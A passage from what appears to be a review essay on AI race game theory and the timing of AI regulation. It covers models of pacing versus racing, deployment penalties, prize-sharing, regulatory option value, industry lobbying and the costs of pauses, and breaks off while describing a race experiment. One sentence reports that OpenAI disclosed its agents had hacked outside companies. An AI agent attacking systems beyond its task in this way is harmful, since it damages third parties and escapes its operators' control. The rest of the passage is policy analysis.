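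Faster safety work extends this period. If g were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the firms could race for about 0.52 units of time beyond the safety level before restraint stopped being in their interest, roughly five times as long. The cutoffs would also fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a danger of 0.8 would rule out always racing as an equilibrium.

As the danger λ rises from 0.8 to about 5, D̄ grows from 0.05 to about 0.17, because firms have more reason to get back to safety. At higher levels D̄ shrinks again, to about 0.09 at λ = 30, because firms that have overshot have little chance of surviving a long pause and may as well earn what they can.

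Two firms left to themselves would stop choosing restraint at D̄, but this is at most a point of no return for the firms, since a government could still supply a counter-incentive. At a distance of 0.1, each firm would need an incentive of about 0.030 to make pausing as good as racing, or roughly 8% of what racing is worth to it. With a constant danger, this share rises as the overshoot grows but never exceeds about 26%. The amount of money needed has no such limit, because profits keep growing with capability. Still, a government that could tax or fine the firms heavily might be able to restrain them well past D̄.

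### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has always been able to see its rival's capability. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival can't see a model until it is deployed, and the model brings no profit or danger before then.

Between the two cutoffs, pacing depends on a threat. Each firm paces as long as it sees its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else. If there is a lag of L before a firm can see its rival racing, a cheat can race unseen for that time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but it cannot erase the lead. Pacing survives only if L is at most a critical value, L*.

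In the example, L* is about 0.35. With a lag of 0.1, cheating is worth 0.373, less than the 0.400 from pacing. With a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 0.410, and the agreement fails even though neither the danger nor the profits have changed. Pacing fails at every lag when the danger is below the middle range and can survive any lag when the danger is above it.

A firm can therefore gain from letting outsiders see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could make this possible, such as those from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Their result also implies that holding back a model for months of testing, a common safety measure, lengthens the lag and gives rivals more reason to suspect the company of racing, unless someone they trust can see the model in the meantime.

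This can be consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information makes races more dangerous, because competitors use the information differently in each model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in a contest with no finish line, and they use it to detect cheating and respond. In a race that somebody wins outright, a team can use the same information to see how close it is to winning or losing. An inspector who could confirm that both companies were keeping to an agreed speed, without revealing exactly how far each had got, might provide much of the benefit with less of the risk.

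### Tan's suicide region

A greater danger generally helps restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to build AGI. Two players can each deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, takes most or all of its value V. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them K. (Tan writes this cost as D, the letter used here for distance above the safety level.)

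Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the player who deploys it first, that deploying it costs 10, and that it has a 50% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 200. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60. A player whose rival deploys first gets none of the prize but still risks the catastrophe, for an expected payoff of −0.5 × 200 = −100. Both options are terrible, but deploying first is better by 40.

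If the loss from the catastrophe is 400 instead, the two payoffs become −160 and −200. Deploying first is still better by 40, because the larger loss lowers both payoffs equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With the original numbers, the region covers values between 20 and 220, and doubling the loss from the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 420.

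Danger can even speed up the race if each player believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Letting the rival deploy first is now worth −120, and deploying first is better by 60. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises this advantage to 80. Tan calls this extra motive to deploy first the "saviour premium". It formalizes the worry that cautious developers have the most reason to fear a reckless winner.

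Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that harm cancels out in Tan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, an accident that led both firms to raise their estimate of λ from 0.4 to 0.8 would make pacing newly possible, provided they had not yet overshot by much.

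### Why the models disagree

In both models, a catastrophe harms both players, so shared harm alone does not explain why the results differ. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same either way, so waiting does not reduce the risk. Both players would get 0 if neither deployed, far better than −60, but neither believes that this is possible.

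The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that if one player waits, the other deploys only with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting is then worth −100q, so deploying first is better only if q is above 0.6. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400, q has to be above 0.8, and if the loss is 4,000, above 0.98. A greater danger now deters any player who sees a real chance that the rival will hold back. Much the same logic appears in Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons. Waiting preserves the peace in a nuclear standoff, so the destructiveness of the weapons discourages a first strike.

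*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, contains both results. In its model, two countries each choose whether to accelerate or keep to a more careful baseline. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

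With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, each country's expected payoff is as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both payoffs and cancels out, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 16 however large c is. If the rival holds back, c appears only in the payoff from accelerating, so a value above 16 is enough to deter it. In general, the countries can sustain mutual restraint when c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B). When c is smaller, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

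Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, whereas the AGI race has already started and rivals accelerate by default. But a company that is racing today may still stop if others do, and Anthropic has said it expects to do so. If such statements are sincere and rivals believe them, the companies are not in the situation Tan describes, even though all of them are racing. If rivals dismiss the statements as tactics, Tan's description fits better.

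Tan's case also arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When two firms are tied and one is certain to keep racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the most capable AI model would advance just as fast anyway. Since the danger is the same either way, it doesn't affect the second firm's choice, and that firm should race.

Restraint also depends on the prize. In Tan's basic case the winner takes everything, and Tan's thresholds come from a single decision to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits side by side, so a firm that slows down can see how its rival responds and speed up again if necessary. Han and colleagues' race has many rounds but ends in a large prize. In that race, developers who began safely and then copied their rival's last move did not make safe development any more common, perhaps because retaliation comes too late to matter when a race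 ends with a winner.

AI today seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because rivals can copy a lead fairly cheaply, but this may change. If AI that speeds up AI research turns small leads into decisive ones, as MacAskill expects, the race will look more like Tan's model. Restraint that depends on firms responding to each other would then be easier to establish before automated research takes over than afterwards.

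Countries might also attack each other's projects. In the model from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two counter-incentives that would. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys first, so that it does not cancel out. A company would have to deposit money in advance, because nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, and would lose the deposit if it deployed without independent safety certification.

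In the example with AGI worth 100, a penalty of just over 80 would remove the advantage of deploying first, because the company expects to pay it half the time. If AGI were worth 200, the penalty would have to be just over 180. The penalty needed in this model grows with the prize, which is one way delay could make restraint harder to secure.

A regulator might instead want to prevent deployment until AGI is valuable enough to justify the danger to both players. That would take a penalty of 400, twice the loss each player would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice what it would lose in global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, and requiring the full amount is more realistic for accidents that are severe but survivable.

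Tan's proposal also differs from the formula, in which the company pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, the company forfeits the deposit for any uncertified launch. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect as the 400.

The other counter-incentive is sharing the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020 that would commit the winner to passing on part of its gains. If the two players split the value of AGI equally, neither would have any reason to hurry. In this example, delaying deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together would require giving the second-place player about 48% of the value.

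Prize-sharing depends on someone being able to enforce the promise to share. If AGI gave the winner as much power as Tan assumes, nobody could make it hand over a 48% share. Even an enforceable promise may not reassure a state that fears domination more than poverty. Prize-sharing therefore works best where the winner's advantage is mostly commercial and courts or governments can still enforce the promise.

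These measures could support monitoring, which Tan regards as useful early in a race and risky near the end. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. But if they report that the leader is about to deploy, the country behind may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

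### How many racers, and how close

The models so far have two players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how market structure affects the way firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are spread over a more fragmented industry, firms put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, if it does arrive, is more likely to end in disaster.

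They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving it. This result resembles Tan's suicide region but comes from a different model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A policy such as restricting access to chips could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Consolidation or a cautious public developer could help in some conditions. If new companies keep entering the race, waiting to act may mean having to restrain a more fragmented industry, though mergers or failures could make it less fragmented.

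Roussel and colleagues consider two states, one ahead of the other, that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. They find four possible situations: both states prefer to pause; both race; each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too; or the leader pauses while the state behind races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

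Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level and the winner's advantage is large. Technological uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

These findings are compatible, even though the winner of a close race is also hard to predict, because both depend on how much extra speed improves a player's chances. In a close race on a well-understood path, a small sprint may decide the outcome. If nobody knows which line of research will lead to superintelligence, or whether any will, the same sprint would help much less. In the RAND example, a country that holds back might then have a 45% chance of coming first instead of 30%. The gain from accelerating against a restrained rival would fall from 16 to 4, and a much smaller shared cost would be enough to make restraint stable.

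### What the models imply about timing

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for waiting. While both firms are below the safety level, they race even under the pacing strategy, because slowing down would reduce their growth and prevent no harm. But this argument for waiting requires everyone to know where the safety level is, and with a margin as narrow as the 0.05 in the example, a small error could take the firms past D̄. Nor is it a reason to delay preparation, because the firms will need a way to observe each other's internal progress from the moment they start pacing.

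The cutoffs in their result about low danger come from comparing different settings of the model, each with its own schedule of danger that the firms know from the start. The cutoffs do not describe a single race in which firms gradually discover how dangerous their products are, so the result does not show that firms race early on, while the danger is low, and become willing to cooperate later as it grows.

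The result about overshooting does describe a single race, because D grows while both firms go faster than safety work. Together, the two results give a plausible account of how restraint could come too late, though this goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh prove. If both firms believe the danger is 0.4, they race, because racing is worth about 0.417 to each and pacing only 0.400. If they then learn that the danger is really 0.8, they can still agree to pause, but only if they learn it within 0.1 units of time after passing the safety level. If they learn it later, neither will want to stop, though both will wish they had paced from the beginning.

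Rising commercial rewards could make restraint unsustainable even without any overshoot. Fudenberg and Koh hold α constant, but if it rose from 2 to 2.7 in the example, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.85. A danger of 0.8 would then be too small to sustain pacing. Impatience can have a similar effect when the danger grows with distance, because impatient firms give less weight to the worst risks, which come later. Debt, or shareholders who demand quick returns, might make firms impatient.

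In the model, the safety level rises at the same speed whether or not the firms pause. This assumption makes early restraint look better than it should. If researchers need stronger AI systems to learn how to make them safe, as Amodei argued when looking back at the 2023 proposals, a very early pause would slow safety work too, so it would gain less than it does in the model.

The RAND researchers' repeated version gives another reason to expect early agreements to be easier. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, and until then the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, these returns matter more than the chance of winning. Suppose accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 6 in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 50% a round, a country will accelerate unless careful development earns at least 6 more per round than accelerating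 alone would. If the chance is 5%, careful development has to earn only about 0.3 more. This reason for restraint disappears if a country's faster programme also sells better products in the meantime. The threat that both will accelerate permanently after a breach can help, provided mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

Uncertainty about who will win could matter even more for an agreement to share the prize. Suppose two risk-neutral players consider a rule that gives 48% of the prize to the one who comes second. While each has a 50% chance of winning, neither loses anything in expectation by agreeing, because each still expects half of the prize. Once one of them has a 90% chance, agreeing to the same rule would cut that player's expected share from 90% to about 52%.

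## Waiting to learn and losing the power to act

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that race too far past the safety level lose their incentive to stop. A government could still make them stop, but it faces Collingridge's dilemma. While it waits to learn about the technology, the industry grows, and the government may lose the power to act on what it has learned.

### The value of keeping a choice open

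In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher were writing about developing natural areas. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can choose when to build a factory holds an option, and building uses it up. The expected profit therefore has to cover both the cost of the factory and the value of the lost option.

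Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a technology that it could never withdraw. The technology is equally likely to be safe, with a benefit of 100, or harmful, with a loss of 60. Allowing it now is worth 20 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology is safe. The government would then allow it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth half of 90, or 45. Waiting is better here because its option value is greater than the benefit lost to the delay.

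If the government could withdraw the technology later, waiting would lose its advantage. Suppose a tenth of the benefit or harm arrives in the first year. The government could allow the technology, watch it for a year, and withdraw it if it proved harmful, losing 6. This approach is worth 47 on average, slightly more than waiting.

The same reasoning counts against rules that nobody can undo. If the possible harm is 140 instead of 60, allowing the technology right away loses 20 on average, so a permanent ban, worth 0, looks better. But a one-year hold is still worth 45, because the government would allow the technology if it turned out to be safe, which a permanent ban rules out.

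Rules are rarely permanent, but they can be hard to change. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so correcting a mistaken statute might take years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* goes further and claims there is a considerable chance that society would ban AI development indefinitely.

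AI deployment is partly reversible too. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files it has published. A country whose offices and factories have reorganised around AI could go back only at great expense.

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies awkwardly to regulators for another reason. An authority that delays a decision about a wilderness also prevents development there in the meantime, but companies can keep developing AI while a government delays writing rules for it. Waiting therefore preserves the government's choice of rules while the companies use up the options for the technology.

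### Learning before use and learning through use

Economic models of AI regulation differ mainly in how people learn what the harms are. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might be open to serious misuse, a risk society learns about over time. In the model, society does best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in a few sectors and speeding up as time passes without bad news.

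They also found that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. This happens when the damage it might do grows in proportion to its productivity, because a sector that has committed to a more powerful technology has more to lose if that technology turns out to be harmful. The 2024 version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds the condition that the damage must be large.

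Left alone, companies adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage it causes. A policy that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough, because misuse matters more in some sectors than in others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors might work best.

Joshua Gans questioned the assumption about learning in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, slow adoption also means slow learning. Adopting AI faster can then be best because it reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger when adoption is reversible. In the example above, a year's delay that taught the government nothing would be worth 18 instead of 45, which is less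 than the 20 from going ahead at once.

A trial is one way to get information without full exposure. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release an algorithm at once or test it in a limited "sandbox" and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the example, a one-year trial with a tenth of the users would be worth about 45, provided the government could end it and it revealed as much as full use would.

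That condition is hard to meet with AI. A trial might reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but not what happens once millions of copies interact, and some side effects appear only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models an AI company that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. Scaling up and letting time pass each reveal something about the danger.

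The regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned, or how far it ignores harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best result it can guarantee without knowing either. The limit caps how much the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. It works because the company in the model is always more willing than society to take risks. If such a company chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have seen a reason for caution that society would share.

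A rule that doesn't rely on companies being honest is useful because they may well not be. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to learn about harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, and so have little incentive to report those harms truthfully.

Koh and Sanguanmoo regard the 2023 proposal to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. That incident supports their view that people learn from scaling, but weakens their claim that the learning had come without significant harm.

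They also show that the speed limit is the only rule of its kind that a regulator would want to keep at every later date. In all of these models, the regulator keeps its power while it learns, but in practice it may lose the ability to keep a rule it still wants.

### An industry that outgrows its regulator

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, drops that assumption in *Regulating AI* (2025). He agrees with Gans that people learn about AI's effects on society mostly by using it. But use also makes the industry grow, and as it grows, it gains political power that it can use to block or reshape regulation. A government therefore learns which rule it needs from the same use that strengthens the companies that would oppose that rule, and by the time it knows enough, it may be too late to pass it.

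In Callander's account, politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, directly or otherwise, so a large market doesn't automatically give an industry political power. That power depends on how many people work for the industry and its suppliers, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry can spend, and whether its supporters live where votes count most. He cites cryptocurrency as a warning. Its largest firms used their enormous market valuations to make the industry the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. AI companies and their investors have since set up their own political funds.

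Lobbying can also narrow the range of technical approaches an industry pursues. The first companies to succeed in a market are usually the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different approach, they can lobby for technical standards that favour their own. Newcomers can foresee this, so they have a reason to copy the established approach, which gives the older companies less to lobby against. The industry then settles on the approach its first companies happened to try.

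In Arthur's account of lock-in, increasing returns at least make the winning technology better as more people adopt it. Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying causes the lock-in. This kind of lock-in might also make racing worse, though Callander doesn't say so. Companies that all follow one approach are likely to stay close together, and Roussel and colleagues found that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level.

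His first remedy is to make it harder to turn market power into political power. A legislature could hand AI regulation to an independent agency, which is harder for lobbyists to influence. A new agency would be less likely to start out serving the industry. Callander asks how finance would look if the United States had created its consumer finance bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. A more modest step is to decide in advance which existing agency is in charge, so that companies can't seek out the friendliest one.

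This remedy may have become harder in the United States. According to a reader's comment on Bullock (2026), a short version of the *Radical Optionality* argument, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency under that rule would still be somewhat insulated from Congress, but not much from a president who favoured the industry.

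The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no part of it has everything it needs to win in politics. For example, a government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a message the public likes. Callander hopes that divided companies would lobby against one another and, in doing so, reveal what they know about the technology. But if this created more frontier developers, it might intensify the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms in a fragmented industry put more of their resources into speed. Separating model developers from the companies that build applications would avoid that risk.

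A government can adopt either remedy before it knows which safety rules AI needs, so both suit an early stage. Callander's chapter is a short argument without equations or data, and it doesn't estimate how fast power shifts. The industry's growth could also create opponents, such as workers who lose their jobs, and the government's position might then improve with time.

### How long to wait: a worked example

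A simple formula shows how the speed of learning and the loss of power together determine when to act. It is an invented illustration, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Let the government's knowledge after t years be 1 − e^(−ηt), which starts at 0 and approaches 1, and let its power to act be e^(−δt), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. If the value of acting is knowledge times power, it is greatest at

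t* = (1/η) × ln(1 + η/δ).

With η = 0.5, the government learns about 39% of what it still doesn't know each year. If δ = 0.25, it loses about 22% of its remaining power each year and should act after about 2.2 years. If δ = 1, it loses about 63% each year and should act after about 0.8 years, when it knows only a third of what there is to know.

| Years waited | Knowledge | Value of acting if δ = 0.25 | Value of acting if δ = 1 |
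|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 4.0 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

If a government expects to lose power slowly but loses it quickly, it gets about half of what it could have had (0.07 instead of 0.15). If it expects to lose power quickly but loses it slowly, it gets about 30% less than it could have had (0.27 instead of 0.38). If it thought the two cases equally likely, it would do best to act after about a year and a half.

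The best achievable value depends only on the ratio of η to δ. Starting from η = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, either doubling the speed of learning or halving the rate at which power is lost raises it from 0.38 to 0.53. But the best time to act is after 1.6 years if the government learns faster, and after 3.2 years if it loses power more slowly.

The formula leaves out the harm AI does while the government waits and the benefits people lose once it acts. It treats action as a single decision, although governments can start with a weak rule and strengthen it. In the formula, half the power achieves half the result, but a bill either passes or fails. If Gans and Callander are right, η and δ aren't independent, because adoption speeds up both learning and the loss of power. Doubling both would leave the best value unchanged but halve the time available to reach it.

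The power to act may not decline smoothly, or at all. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives. A government that expected this would have a reason to wait even while the industry grew, as long as the change came before the harm it feared.

### Which kinds of work should come early

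In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when a year of somebody's work does the most good, and found that it depends on the kind of work.

Narrowly targeted work, such as research on one specific danger, is usually more useful when done later. People are nearsighted about the future, in Ord's phrase, and may prepare for the wrong version of a distant danger. Setting a course, learning skills and recruiting people are more useful early. The course affects everything that follows, and changing it gets harder once a lot of work has gone into it. Skills learned sooner can be used for longer. Recruiting multiplies the labour available later, since someone who spends a year bringing in two colleagues adds two years of work for every year that both stay.

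Ord noted an exception for research whose steps must be done in order. Adding people at the end can't make up for a late start on such research, so even some narrowly targeted work has to begin early.

Ord recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth over the following decade and moving to specific risks in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024. For anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years, his reasoning favours more targeted work now, because there is less time for the benefits of recruiting people and building institutions to outweigh the effort. He was writing about people trying to reduce risk, who lose little by preparing, and he didn't consider opponents who would grow stronger in the meantime.

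### Capacity, precaution, markets and resilience

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" applies much the same division of labour to governments. They assume that AI might change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that the ability to provide it takes years to build. They conclude that governments should spend heavily on that ability now and hold back on rules that would slow innovation.

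The measures they favour include reports from developers to government, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, better pay for technical staff, government testing of models, and stronger security against theft. These cost companies little. Under one federal reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration did not pursue, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

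Winter and Bullock argue against detailed early rules partly because such rules can become badly outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency that can update them. They also oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws because these would remove options before Congress had replaced them.

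Leicht (2024) reached a similar view in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* by looking at the politics. The push for binding rules after ChatGPT's release had immediate drawbacks and promised benefits only later, and it left organised opponents who will mobilise faster next time. Safety advocates also lost some credibility when dangers they had warned about didn't arrive as soon as predicted. The government institutes set up to test AI models, by contrast, built expertise and met much less resistance. Leicht concedes that this argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents first.

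Some of those dangers soon arrived. In December 2024, Leicht listed models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks among technologies that did not yet exist. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock could cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Rules for that capability would have been speculative in 2024, but waiting for proof left little time to write them.

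Supporters of precautionary restriction would put the burden of proof on developers, for instance through licences granted only to systems shown to be safe. Their best argument is that extinction would be permanent, so even a small chance of it outweighs large ordinary gains. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. The first reply is weak against a short delay, which would only postpone those benefits. The second depends on whether other governments would restrict AI too.

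The opposite approach is "permissionless innovation", a phrase associated with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Its supporters think governments should enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards, and otherwise let companies build. They point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept a clean source of energy too expensive and so prolonged deaths from air pollution. They can also cite *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which finds that in many scenarios, making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. But liability works only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay, which is why Tan wanted deposits in advance.

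The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restricting access to powerful models is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, so governments should strengthen defences instead. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, only as fast as organisations change, which would leave time to learn and adapt. There may be much less time if AI speeds up its own development.

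Resilience doesn't slow AI development, and it might make restraint harder to agree on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have less reason to slow down when the danger is lower. That would be a loss if better defences protected the companies more than the public, but not if they had reduced the danger for everyone.

### The costs of restraint

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down if the evidence warrants it, and he calls developing this ability "building the brakes". He also describes the possible downsides of using the brakes.

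The most obvious drawback of delay is that, if safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, people would die each year who could have been saved. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks a slowdown could easily lower the risk that much in each of its first few years, but not necessarily for decades. This is also a reason not to demand near-certain safety before lifting a restriction.

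Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. He thinks the problem is manageable within a country because a regulator can stop or approve AI projects without running any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. But there is no neutral regulator for rivals such as the United States and China. Inspectors who studied an American company's methods closely enough to approve its next model might pass them to China. Governments might therefore merge their projects, or one dominant state might enforce the rules on everyone else.

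He replies that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments, and that extra time could help societies strengthen their checks on it. An agreement could split oversight among several bodies and expire unless its members renewed it. He still counts the problem among his central concerns. He also takes seriously the risk that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states, and criticises safety advocates for being too reluctant to admit it.

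Clumsy restrictions could also cause a backlash, turning people against safety measures without making anyone safer. Leicht's account of SB 1047's opponents suggests that this can happen even when a bill fails. Carlsmith mostly responds by insisting on restraint that is skilfully designed and responsive to evidence, which is sound advice but difficult to put into practice.

A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, often called an overhang. If chips keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, progress could be very fast once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that safety researchers would then have less time with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them.

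*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would also reduce research, investment and hiring, so developers couldn't resume at the point the old trend would have reached. A reader objected in a comment that chip makers would keep improving their chips. If each of three new generations were four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The historical evidence favours the essay. A discussion of the AI Impacts study concludes that overhangs are uncommon, with land speed records as a partial example. But few of the technologies studied depended on an input that other industries would have kept improving, as they might improve chips.

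The kind of restraint Carlsmith prefers would make a jump less likely. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and limits on computing power would tighten as algorithms improved. He doesn't want a single pause after which the race resumes.

Algorithmic progress also limits how long restraint can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause should slow this progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at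 least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research.

### Whether capacity changes the race

Radical optionality doesn't do enough about companies' incentives. A company that reports to a regulator and protects its whistleblowers still loses its customers if it pauses while a rival doesn't. Winter and Bullock choose measures that barely burden companies, and such measures will rarely change what companies gain by racing.

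Information is a partial exception. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model can depend on companies being unable to hide their progress for long, and government testers could help ensure that. But testers would have to share some information with a company's rivals to reassure them, and Winter and Bullock want sensitive reports to stay confidential.

Capacity also makes later penalties more credible, since a government can't fine a company for breaking a rule if nobody in government can tell that it did. But capacity doesn't make the government more willing to impose those penalties. In the worked example with δ = 0.25, a government that doubled its speed of learning and then waited four years would get a value of 0.36. If it had acted after 2.2 years, it could have got 0.38 without learning faster.

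The "if-then" commitments that Winter and Bullock mention could reduce this danger. These are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A legislature could set the trigger and the penalty while it still had the power to pass them, and let an agency work out the technical details later. Companies that wanted to escape the rule would then have to get a law repealed, which is usually harder than stopping one from passing. A badly chosen trigger would be hard to change for the same reason.

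## What laboratory experiments show about races and thresholds

The models of races and regulation assume that companies and governments work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can test parts of these models by paying people to play similar games. The players are mostly students and online volunteers competing for a few pounds or euros. But the experimenters know the payoffs exactly because they set them, while nobody knows the exact payoffs in the AI race.

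### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest test of the race models. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in every round. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

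Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and only if that player won or tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half of the rounds ran half that risk. The table shows the expected points of a player who makes the same choice in every round of a race of average length.

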